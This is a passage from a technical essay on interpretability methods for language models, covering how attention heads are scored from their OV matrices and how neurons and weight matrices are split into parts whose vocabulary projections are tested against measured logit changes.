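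A ranking test also can't show which lens better predicts a component's effect. To find out, researchers would need to compute two lists for each component, one with W_U alone and one with the Jacobian, then ablate the component on ordinary text and compare both lists with the measured changes in the logits. The swap experiments come closest, but they test directions chosen using the lens, not the neurons, heads and SAE features whose lists people read.

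## How are attention heads scored, when they map input tokens to output tokens?

An attention head's output depends on the token it attends to, so a single token list doesn't describe it well. A head might raise the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France", and of "Cairo" when it attends to "Egypt". A merged list would contain the capitals without showing which country leads to which. Singular directions split a head's matrix into several lists, but the pairs are hard to recover from those too.

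### From a list to a table

The product of a head's value and output matrices, called the OV matrix, turns the vector at the attended position into the vector that the head adds at the current position. Elhage and colleagues placed this product between the embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every pair of tokens:

M = E · W_OV · W_Uᵀ

Each row of M stands for a token that the head might attend to, and each column for a token whose logit might change. Suppose a head in the toy model doubles every vector it reads. "Cold", with the vector (0.8, 0.6), becomes (1.6, 1.2), whose dot product with the vector for "ice", (1, 0), is 1.6. With tied embeddings, the table for three tokens is:

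| Attended token | Change in "ice" | Change in "cold" | Change in "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| cold | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| tax | −1.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so this head copies whatever it attends to. It raises "ice" by 2.0 after attending to "ice" but lowers it by 1.2 after attending to "tax", which a single token list could not express.

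Each row assumes that the head gives one token its full attention. If the head gives 75% of its attention to "ice" and 25% to "tax", it raises "ice" by 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.2. "Cold" also rises by 1.2, so the head no longer raises "ice" more than "cold", even though it mostly attends to "ice".

In GPT-2, the table for one head has 2.5 billion entries. That is too many to read, so researchers usually pick a set of token pairs and check how the head scores them. They also tend to replace the raw embeddings with the output of the first MLP layer, which changes the token vectors before later heads use them.

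### The copying score

An early score of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. If Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect this choice by replacing each head's direct contribution with its value on a sentence with other names. Three heads strongly favoured the right name. These "name movers" attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy the name they attended to.

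To test whether a head copies names, the researchers took the vector for a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The copying score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the top five tokens. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

Two other heads lowered the logit of the correct name. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they lower the logits of the names they attend to.

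The copying score confirmed a guess about heads that a causal test had already identified. It was computed only on names, so a head that copies every word would also pass. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found mover heads in GPT-2 Medium that copy more generally from a list of options.

### Scoring a relation from the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea from copying to 20 relations. These include country to capital, word to antonym, word to first letter, and English to Spanish. For a relation R with a set D of token pairs (s, t), a head's score is

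φ_R = (number of pairs in which t is among the top k tokens of row s) / |D|

For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, and 25 in two Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary has more variants of each word. The suppression score uses the lowest-scoring tokens in the row instead. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%.

This threshold is lenient. Pythia's vocabulary has single tokens for both names in only 32 country–capital pairs, so five correct pairs are enough to pass. Elhelo and Geva tested the threshold on random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's OV matrices. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Few published scores for token lists have been checked so directly against noise.

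Comparison with random matrices doesn't rule out heads that map inputs to the right category of output but not to the right member of it. A head that mapped every country to the same ten capitals would get 10 of Pythia's 32 pairs right, or 31%. Scoring shuffled pairs, such as France with Cairo, would detect this. The strongest capital heads in both Pythia models score 97%, which no fixed list of ten could reach, but a head that scores 20% might be doing something much less specific than its label suggests.

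### Do the scores match what heads do on real prompts?

Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output onto the vocabulary. They computed the same score from these outputs and correlated it, across heads, with the score from the weights. They did this twice, once forcing each head to attend only to the source word and once letting it attend normally.

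| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, source word only | Llama-3.1 8B, normal attention | GPT-2 xl, source word only | GPT-2 xl, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Work to location (chef, kitchen) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

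The two scores agree well for most relations, so the embedding can usually stand in for the vector a head reads in these simple prompts. But a high correlation doesn't mean any head performs the relation. For homophones in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation is 0.85, although no head scores above 8%. Both scores also use the same unembedding matrix, so their agreement can't show whether later layers preserve the head's output.

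Elhelo and Geva used ablation to test whether a model relies on the heads that score highest for a relation. They set the outputs of those heads to zero at the last position of the prompt and measured accuracy on questions that need the relation. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Relation | Pythia 12B, intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Llama-3.1 8B, intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
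|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 22 | 91 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 98 | 49 | 99 |
| Name copying | 100 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 100 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 98 | 91 | 95 |
| Object to category | 78 | 39 | 68 | 74 | 66 | 75 |
| Noun to pronoun | 88 | 46 | 86 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

In Pythia 12B, removing the relation heads hurt performance far more than removing random heads for every relation tested, and it usually hurt other tasks much less. The results for Llama are weaker. Removing 35 pronoun heads had no effect, and removing 54 English-to-Spanish heads raised accuracy from 94% to 97%. Llama may have other ways to do these tasks, or the scoring method may have selected the wrong heads.

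These experiments support the ranking of heads as a group more than the label on any one head. For the country-to-capital relation, Elhelo and Geva removed 75 heads from Pythia 12B, but only 31 of them pass the 15% threshold. They removed 19 heads from Llama-3.1 8B, and 5 of them pass.

Ablation damage also doesn't show what a head contributes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its arithmetic with clock times. Quirke then moved the leading head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head therefore seemed to carry general information about the prompt and showed no sign of carrying an instruction to add. Elhelo and Geva's relation heads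 have not been tested this way, and a head could matter for questions about capitals without looking up the capital itself.

### Labelling heads automatically

Checking heads against a fixed set of relations misses any other pattern, so Elhelo and Geva also built a pipeline that works without predefined relations. For each head, it selects the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix lengthens by the largest factor, and takes the top five output tokens from each one's row. GPT-4o then describes the pattern or answers "Unclear".

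One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps "periodontal" to "dental", "retinal" to "eye" and "psori" to "skin". A merged list of the second head's outputs would look like a loose collection of body parts, but a table that pairs each input with its output shows that the head maps medical terms to the body part concerned.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20 to 60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

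In 87% of the errors, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. It found a pattern in 95% of the heads where the students saw one. These figures imply that it also described a pattern in more than a third of the heads where the students saw none, and that about a quarter of its descriptions were for such heads. The true share of readable heads is therefore probably closer to half than to 62%. However, the students used a strict standard, counting a pattern only if it covered at least 20 of the 30 rows.

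Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, label heads in newer models by treating their singular vectors as features and describing those features from their activations. The labels are therefore no longer independent of the text the model is run on.

### A head that lowers repeated words

The most thorough test of a single head's table concerns one of the two heads in GPT-2 Small that had lowered the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Copy Suppression* that this head suppresses words of every kind, not just names. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

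The weights fit this account. For 84.7% of GPT-2's tokens, the token itself is among the ten that the head would lower most after attending to it. McDougall and colleagues then selected cases from ordinary web text in which the head attended strongly to a word. In 78% of them, that word was among the ten tokens the head's direct effect lowered most, so the table predicts the head's behaviour on real text well.

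A second table, built from the matrices that determine where the head attends, has a row for each token the model might be about to predict and a column for each token that might appear earlier in the text. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score in the row was in that same token's column. When the model is about to predict a token, the head should therefore attend to an earlier copy of it.

To find out how much of the head's effect this explains, they removed everything the account doesn't mention. From each attended word, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same word. They also kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. The result is

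effect explained = 1 − D(stripped head) / D(no head)

where D is the average KL divergence from the normal model's predictions. "No head" means that they replaced the head's direct effect with its average. If removing the head gives a divergence of 0.010 and stripping it gives 0.0023, the account explains 77%.

The measured figure was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which words it reads gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from outputs that do something other than suppress the attended word.

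The 76.9% figure is easy to overinterpret. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits, so the figure resembles a share of variance. The unexplained 23.1% corresponds to logit changes about 48% as large as the head's full effect. The test also used the model's actual predictions to select the words, so the score doesn't come from the weights alone. A version that stayed closer to the weights on the attention side recovered less.

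Still, the account covers ordinary text, whereas most explanations of heads cover only one task. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium, and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models, which have untied embeddings. Suppression seems to be common, since 20 to 36% of the heads that Elhelo and Geva classified with their relation scores suppress the targets of at least one relation.

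### Where the head attends

A row of the OV table shows what would happen if the head attended to that token. It doesn't predict when the head will do so, and many heads rarely do. When Elhelo and Geva scored every head in GPT-2 Small for name copying, they found 21 besides the three name movers. Wang and colleagues had already identified six of these as backups that take over when the name movers are removed. One of the 21, a head in layer 8, has a name-copying score of 88% based on its weights. On "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name only 23% of the time. On a prompt with examples of names repeated after an arrow, it did so 92% of the time.

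Attention varies between models too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used replacement tests to find the head that most strongly suppresses a repeated name in each of three models. That head gave the name 93% of its attention in the 160-million-parameter model but 34% in the 410-million-parameter one. If the two heads' tables had the same row for the name, the predicted effect would be nearly three times as large in the smaller model.

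Work on newer models has mostly moved to scores that use a head's actual attention. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions about a fact hidden in a long text, where finding the answer requires understanding the fact rather than matching words. A head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with it. The weight table wouldn't show this, because the link comes from the text and isn't in the embedding of "Tower".

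For each position j, they compute

contribution = attention to j × (u · W_O · v_j)

where v_j is the head's value vector at that position, W_O is its output matrix and u is the answer token's row in the unembedding matrix. A head scores high if its contributions come from the hidden fact more than from the rest of the text.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, by replacing the vectors that direct their attention with averages, reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, measured by ROUGE-L, from 0.401 to zero. Disabling heads chosen by an older score that looks for literal copying reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling heads chosen by attention alone reduced it to 0.148. Across six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, scores that included what the head writes gave more reliable results than attention alone, but not always better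 ones. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage.

These scores select heads on the assumption that their output goes straight to the logits, so removing them might hurt performance for that reason alone. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contribute strongly to the answer from other parts of the text, and performance stayed near normal.

A score that includes attention can still miss the relevant heads if the scoring task is too different from the task of interest. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) scored heads on repeated random sequences, multiplying how well each head attends to the right earlier position by how strongly it promotes the token there. It compared the 20 highest-scoring heads with the 20 that had the largest causal effect when small models read off an answer from their written arithmetic. The two sets shared seven heads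 in a Gemma model, five in a Llama model and two in a Qwen model, where two is close to chance. The relevant heads can also change within one answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that the heads retrieving information at a given step and a fixed top 20 had 18 to 46% of their combined set in common.

### Other heads and longer names

A head can also matter by changing what other heads attend to, which its OV table doesn't show. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes such a case in Llama-3.2-3B. Disabling sixteen heads with high scores on a generic copying task made heads in the middle layers attend to parts of the prompt they had been ignoring, so the sixteen heads had been suppressing that attention. From their scores alone, one would have expected them to supply copied tokens.

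The table handles names and concepts that span several tokens poorly, because each row and column stands for one token. The problem seems manageable on the input side. Elhelo and Geva repeated their correlation test with source words of several tokens, reading each head's output at the last one. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single tokens, and sometimes higher. The targets still had to be single tokens, so the test could not include a capital such as "Buenos Aires" as a target.

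Some heads seem to work with whole concepts. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from "concept induction heads", which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning. Ablation showed that the first kind matters for verbatim copying and the second for tasks that depend on word meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the OV matrices of the strongest concept heads and applies the result to the model's activation vectors. The activation vector at the last token of a long name can represent the whole name, which no row of an embedding matrix does.

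## Does splitting a component into parts give token lists that hold up better?

A neuron that serves several concepts has only one output vector, so its token list mixes those concepts and gets a low coherence score. The low score may come from interpreting the whole neuron at once rather than from a failure of vocabulary projection.

Suppose a neuron's output vector is the sum of the toy component's vector, (2, 0.5), and a second vector, (−1.2, 1.6), that points towards "tax".

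| Token | First part | Second part | Whole neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| tax | −0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| ice | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| the | −0.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

The neuron's list begins "cold, tax, ice" and has no obvious theme, although each part's list does. But any vector can be the first part if the second makes up the difference. For example, (0.8, 0) and (0, 2.1) add up to the same neuron. A splitting method therefore needs a criterion for choosing one set of parts, and those parts then need to be tested against the model's behaviour.

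Splitting a neuron into parts can explain more about its input than its output. Different texts may match different parts of its input vector, which would explain why it fires on unrelated subjects. But the neuron always adds all the parts of its output vector together, in the same proportions, so each unit of activation raises "ice" by 0.8, whatever the first part's list shows. Splitting can make this direct effect easier to read, but no split can predict it better than the whole neuron's scores do.

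### How ROTATE splits a neuron

ROTATE, the method that Avrahamy and colleagues developed, chooses the parts by kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores. It takes a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a vector v that minimises

L = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards concentrated scores, and the rest penalises moving away from w. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The search works as follows:

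1. Draw a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to it, which gives v = w − 2 · (w · h) / |h|² · h. This is called a Householder reflection, and it changes the direction of w but not its length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and compute the loss.
3. Adjust h to lower the loss, for up to 3,000 steps. The final v is a "vocabulary channel".
4. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores in v, so that they no longer count towards kurtosis.
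5. Start again from w with a new h. Stop after 50 channels.

For the neuron in the table, h = (1, −1) turns (0.8, 2.1) into (2.1, 0.8). The scores become 2.16 for "cold", 2.1 for "ice" and −0.62 for "tax", so the reflected vector has a clear theme. Its cosine with the original vector is 0.67.

Without masking, 20 searches mostly found the same direction, and the directions they found together accounted for only 19% of the length of the original vector, compared with 78% with masking. The search is stable across different random starting vectors, with an average cosine of 0.9 between the best-matching channels from separate runs.

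No single label would cover all the channels of one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Its input channels include "ride, riding, rides, bike" and "donkey, horse, mule". On the output side, it suppresses words for riding and mechanics and promotes "mother, mom, father".

### Do the parts explain when a neuron fires?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. ROTATE finds the channels without using any text, but a language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some text that activated the neuron.

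In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the first set. The completeness test matched each text that strongly activates the neuron to the best-fitting channel. A judge then had to pick out that channel's description from a set that also included four descriptions of other neurons' channels.

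The SAE baselines used the 15 SAE features that best matched each neuron's weight vector. The table shows the better of two ways of describing those features.

| Test | Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness | Best SAE baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
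| Completeness | ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | Best SAE baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness | Random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did best in every comparison, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the faithfulness test. The SAE features are also a fairly weak baseline, because the SAEs were trained to split the residual stream rather than a neuron's weights, and because the completeness test drew from 50 ROTATE channels, compared with 15 SAE features.

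Avrahamy and colleagues also tried two simpler ways of splitting the weights, each on 20 Gemma neurons (the descriptions of the samples differ slightly). One took the top 50 tokens of the ordinary projection as the first part, the next 50 as the second, and so on. It scored 0.10 on faithfulness and 0.04 on completeness. The other used FastICA, a standard algorithm for separating mixed signals, and scored 0.25 on faithfulness and 0.18 on completeness.

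The completeness score of 0.04 is far below the 0.20 expected from guessing. The judge must have avoided those descriptions, perhaps because they were vague next to the alternatives. This suggests some of ROTATE's advantage could come from its descriptions being more specific, even when they are wrong. Pairing each text with a different channel of the same neuron would help check this.

The input-side ablation is more direct. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each activating text to the channel whose dot product with the residual stream was largest. They then removed one channel at a time from the neuron's gate vector, which is one of its two input vectors in a gated MLP. Removing the assigned channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged.

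This result follows partly from how channels are assigned. If v has length 1, removing it lowers the gate's response to a residual stream x by (w · v)(v · x), and the assigned channel is by definition the one with the largest v · x. But this doesn't guarantee that one channel would account for nearly the whole response, so the result is good evidence that the channels separate the texts on which a neuron fires. The evidence would be stronger with a control that removed arbitrary directions whose dot products with w and x are equally large.

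### Better descriptions of neurons

Avrahamy and colleagues next combined the descriptions of 50 input-side channels into one description of the whole neuron. They compared these descriptions with those from two other methods on 150 Llama neurons. The first method, MaxAct++, selects the best of several descriptions written from activating text. The second combines 20 activating texts with the neuron's ordinary token lists. A judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better.

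ROTATE won in nearly all settings. It beat MaxAct++ in 63 to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. It nearly tied with the combination of text and token lists on the texts that activated the neuron most, and did better on texts that activated it moderately.

The split token lists may not be the reason for these wins. Each of the 50 channel descriptions could draw on five activating texts, so the final description could reflect up to 250 texts, compared with 20 for the competitor that also used token lists. The judge also saw only texts on which the neuron fired, so a description that listed many subjects would gain from every correct one and lose little from the wrong ones. Adding texts on which the neuron doesn't fire would penalise such descriptions.

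### What the output-side ablation measures

The tests so far concern when a neuron fires. To test what it promotes, Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a model and has the model put it into words. The prompt contains several words, each written twice, followed by a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector with the neuron's output vector and had the model write many continuations of up to eight tokens.

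They measured the share of generated tokens that were among the channel's top 50, before and after removing the channel from the output vector. The share fell by 87 to 90% on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14 to 24%, with a standard deviation of 55 points or more. In one example, the top tokens of a channel for "wasn't" and "didn't" made up about 18% of the generated tokens before the channel was removed and 2% afterwards.

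This shows that the model can extract the channel's words from the vector, and that removing the channel makes them hard to extract. It doesn't measure what happens when the neuron fires on ordinary text. A neuron in layer 18 writes to the residual stream there, so only later layers can process what it writes. Here the vector entered before the first layer, as if it were a word in the prompt, and every layer processed it. In Llama, which has untied embeddings, this also puts an output vector where the model normally takes an input vector.

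Avrahamy and colleagues also multiplied the output vector by 400, making it far longer than usual. MLP output vectors in Gemma have lengths of about 0.5 to 2, and the scaling was meant to bring the vector into the normal range for token embeddings, which is 100 to 150. That is reasonable for reading a vector, but it can't show how much the neuron changes a prediction.

The missing experiment is to remove one channel from the neuron's output weights, run the model on text where the neuron fires, and record the logits of the channel's tokens. The removal's direct effect on each token is easy to calculate in advance, so the experiment would show how much of that effect remains after the later layers. Removing a random direction of equal size as a control would show whether the result is specific to the channel.

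### The danger of optimising a coherence score

A high coherence score is some evidence about a component nobody selected for its score, but much weaker evidence about a vector an algorithm built to score well. ROTATE's searches often ended at glitch tokens until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded those tokens. Ordinary words can cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. If the token vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, a vector that points exactly at one token gives it a score of 1, and the other tokens' scores have a standard deviation of 1/48. That token is 48 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a kurtosis of 48⁴/256,000, or about 21. Such a vector exists for every token, regardless of what the neuron does.

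The penalty for moving away from w doesn't rule these directions out. Suppose w has a kurtosis of zero and is perpendicular to the vector for "tax", so the neuron has no effect on "tax". A mixture of 0.6 parts w and 0.8 parts "tax", both scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 0.6 with w and a kurtosis of about 8.5. With λ at 0.3, the best value in the researchers' search, the penalty is 0.4 and the reward is 0.67. The loss falls from 0 to −0.27, and the channel has "tax" at the top of its token list.

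Real embeddings make this easier, because variants such as "tax", "Tax" and "taxes" have similar vectors and raise the kurtosis together. Their similarity would also make the list look coherent. The starting point offers some protection, because a random reflection hardly moves a vector in 2,304 dimensions. Every search therefore begins close to w and should favour words that already stand out in w's projection.

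One of Avrahamy and colleagues' checks suggests that the channels nevertheless move far from the original vectors. They looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the ordinary projections of 20 gate vectors. Only 2.9% were among the top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, but the researchers present the result as a strength, because the channels reveal tokens missing from the ordinary list.

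The median rank could also fall near the middle because some channels suppress their tokens, which would mix very low ranks with very high ones. The full distribution of ranks would show whether this more favourable explanation is right. If output vectors gave the same result and most ranks were near the middle, the neuron would push the channel's tokens about as much as an average token, and softmax would cancel the effect.

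Running ROTATE on random vectors would directly measure how many readable channels the search finds in noise. The random baseline in the completeness test can't measure this because it uses channels of other neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises the same concern about decompositions in general, which may reflect optimisation pressure rather than the model's computation. It avoids the problem by studying individual weights as the model learned them.

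### Splitting a whole layer by strength

Singular value decomposition, which the Conjecture researchers had used to get readable lists from GPT-2, splits a layer's matrix into perpendicular directions ordered by strength. It doesn't use the vocabulary or optimise coherence. Unlike an output channel of a single neuron, each direction has its own activation, so it can be active on one text and inactive on another.

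*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) uses SVD to split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into pieces called Detector-Effector Units. Each unit has two singular vectors, a detector and an effector. The detector responds to a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the unit writes the effector. Subspace Contribution Analysis then measures each unit's direct causal contribution to a prediction. The framework, Native Network Anatomy (NaNA), is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an extra network such as an SAE.

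For an MLP's output matrix, ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of a unit to a token's logit is

contribution = s · (d · a) · (f · e)

Here s is the unit's strength, d its detector, f its effector, a the list of neuron activations and e the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The last factor is the token's score in the effector's projection, and the other factors together are the unit's activation, so the product is a direct effect.

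NaNA ranks the units by their contribution to a chosen token. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few top-ranked units can recover the model's prediction of that token. Recovery alone is a lenient test, because keeping only the top units can remove the ones that count against the token. If three units contribute +3, +2 and −4 to "ice", keeping the top two raises the total from 1 to 5. This would also work for arbitrary perpendicular directions, so the useful comparison is with a random split ranked the same way.

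Yan and colleagues use a stricter procedure to evaluate their method, which splits a matrix into units with few connections. They rank the units on one set of prompts and test them on another, first keeping only the selected units and then removing only those. They don't test token lists, but the same procedure could show whether units with clear lists matter more than others.

The assumption that singular directions correspond to concepts also needs support. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) write in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that work on attention matrices has lacked sound justification for it, and they investigate when it holds.

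### Do the split lists predict logits?

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, compared the token scores of singular directions with measured changes in logits. They divided the columns of each matrix in Gemma-2-2B into tiles and took the two strongest singular directions of each tile. They scaled each direction to a length of 2, which is small compared with Gemma's embeddings, added it to the layer's output, and averaged the changes in logits over up to eight texts.

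The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes over the vocabulary.

| Layers | MLP directions | Attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The MLP directions' token scores barely predict their total effect in the first six layers, but they predict it well in the last layer, where no later layer can respond to the MLP. Splitting a matrix evidently doesn't remove the gap between direct and total effects. The experiment can't show whether splitting narrows the gap, because Manvi and Tajreen didn't run the same test on whole neurons. The correlation also covers the entire vocabulary, so it gives little weight to the few tokens a reader would see.

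Their overall result, that all 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed, is much less informative than the table. A correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass the steering test, which counted only from layer 6 onward and only for matrices that write to the residual stream.

Manvi and Tajreen also conclude that tiles give better directions than the whole matrix. They measured how much of a layer's output lies along each direction, compared with a random one. In the MLP of layer 12, the average was 0.122 for tiles and 0.015 for the whole matrix. But the default settings give 36 directions, and the average for 36 perpendicular directions can't exceed 1/36, or 0.028. The whole-matrix directions therefore captured about half of the output in total. The tiles could average 0.122 only if many of them found nearly the same direction, so the higher average isn't evidence that tiling found more distinct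 parts.

Another approach is to choose the parts by their effects. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, developed adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which looks for simple parts of the weights that preserve the model's behaviour when many other parts are removed, even when some of the removals are chosen to break the model. This is demanding, and in Yan and colleagues' tests on single matrices, the original version didn't reproduce the model closely enough to be included in their comparison of circuits. But VPD's objective doesn't reward readable token lists, so if its parts had them, the search couldn't be the reason.
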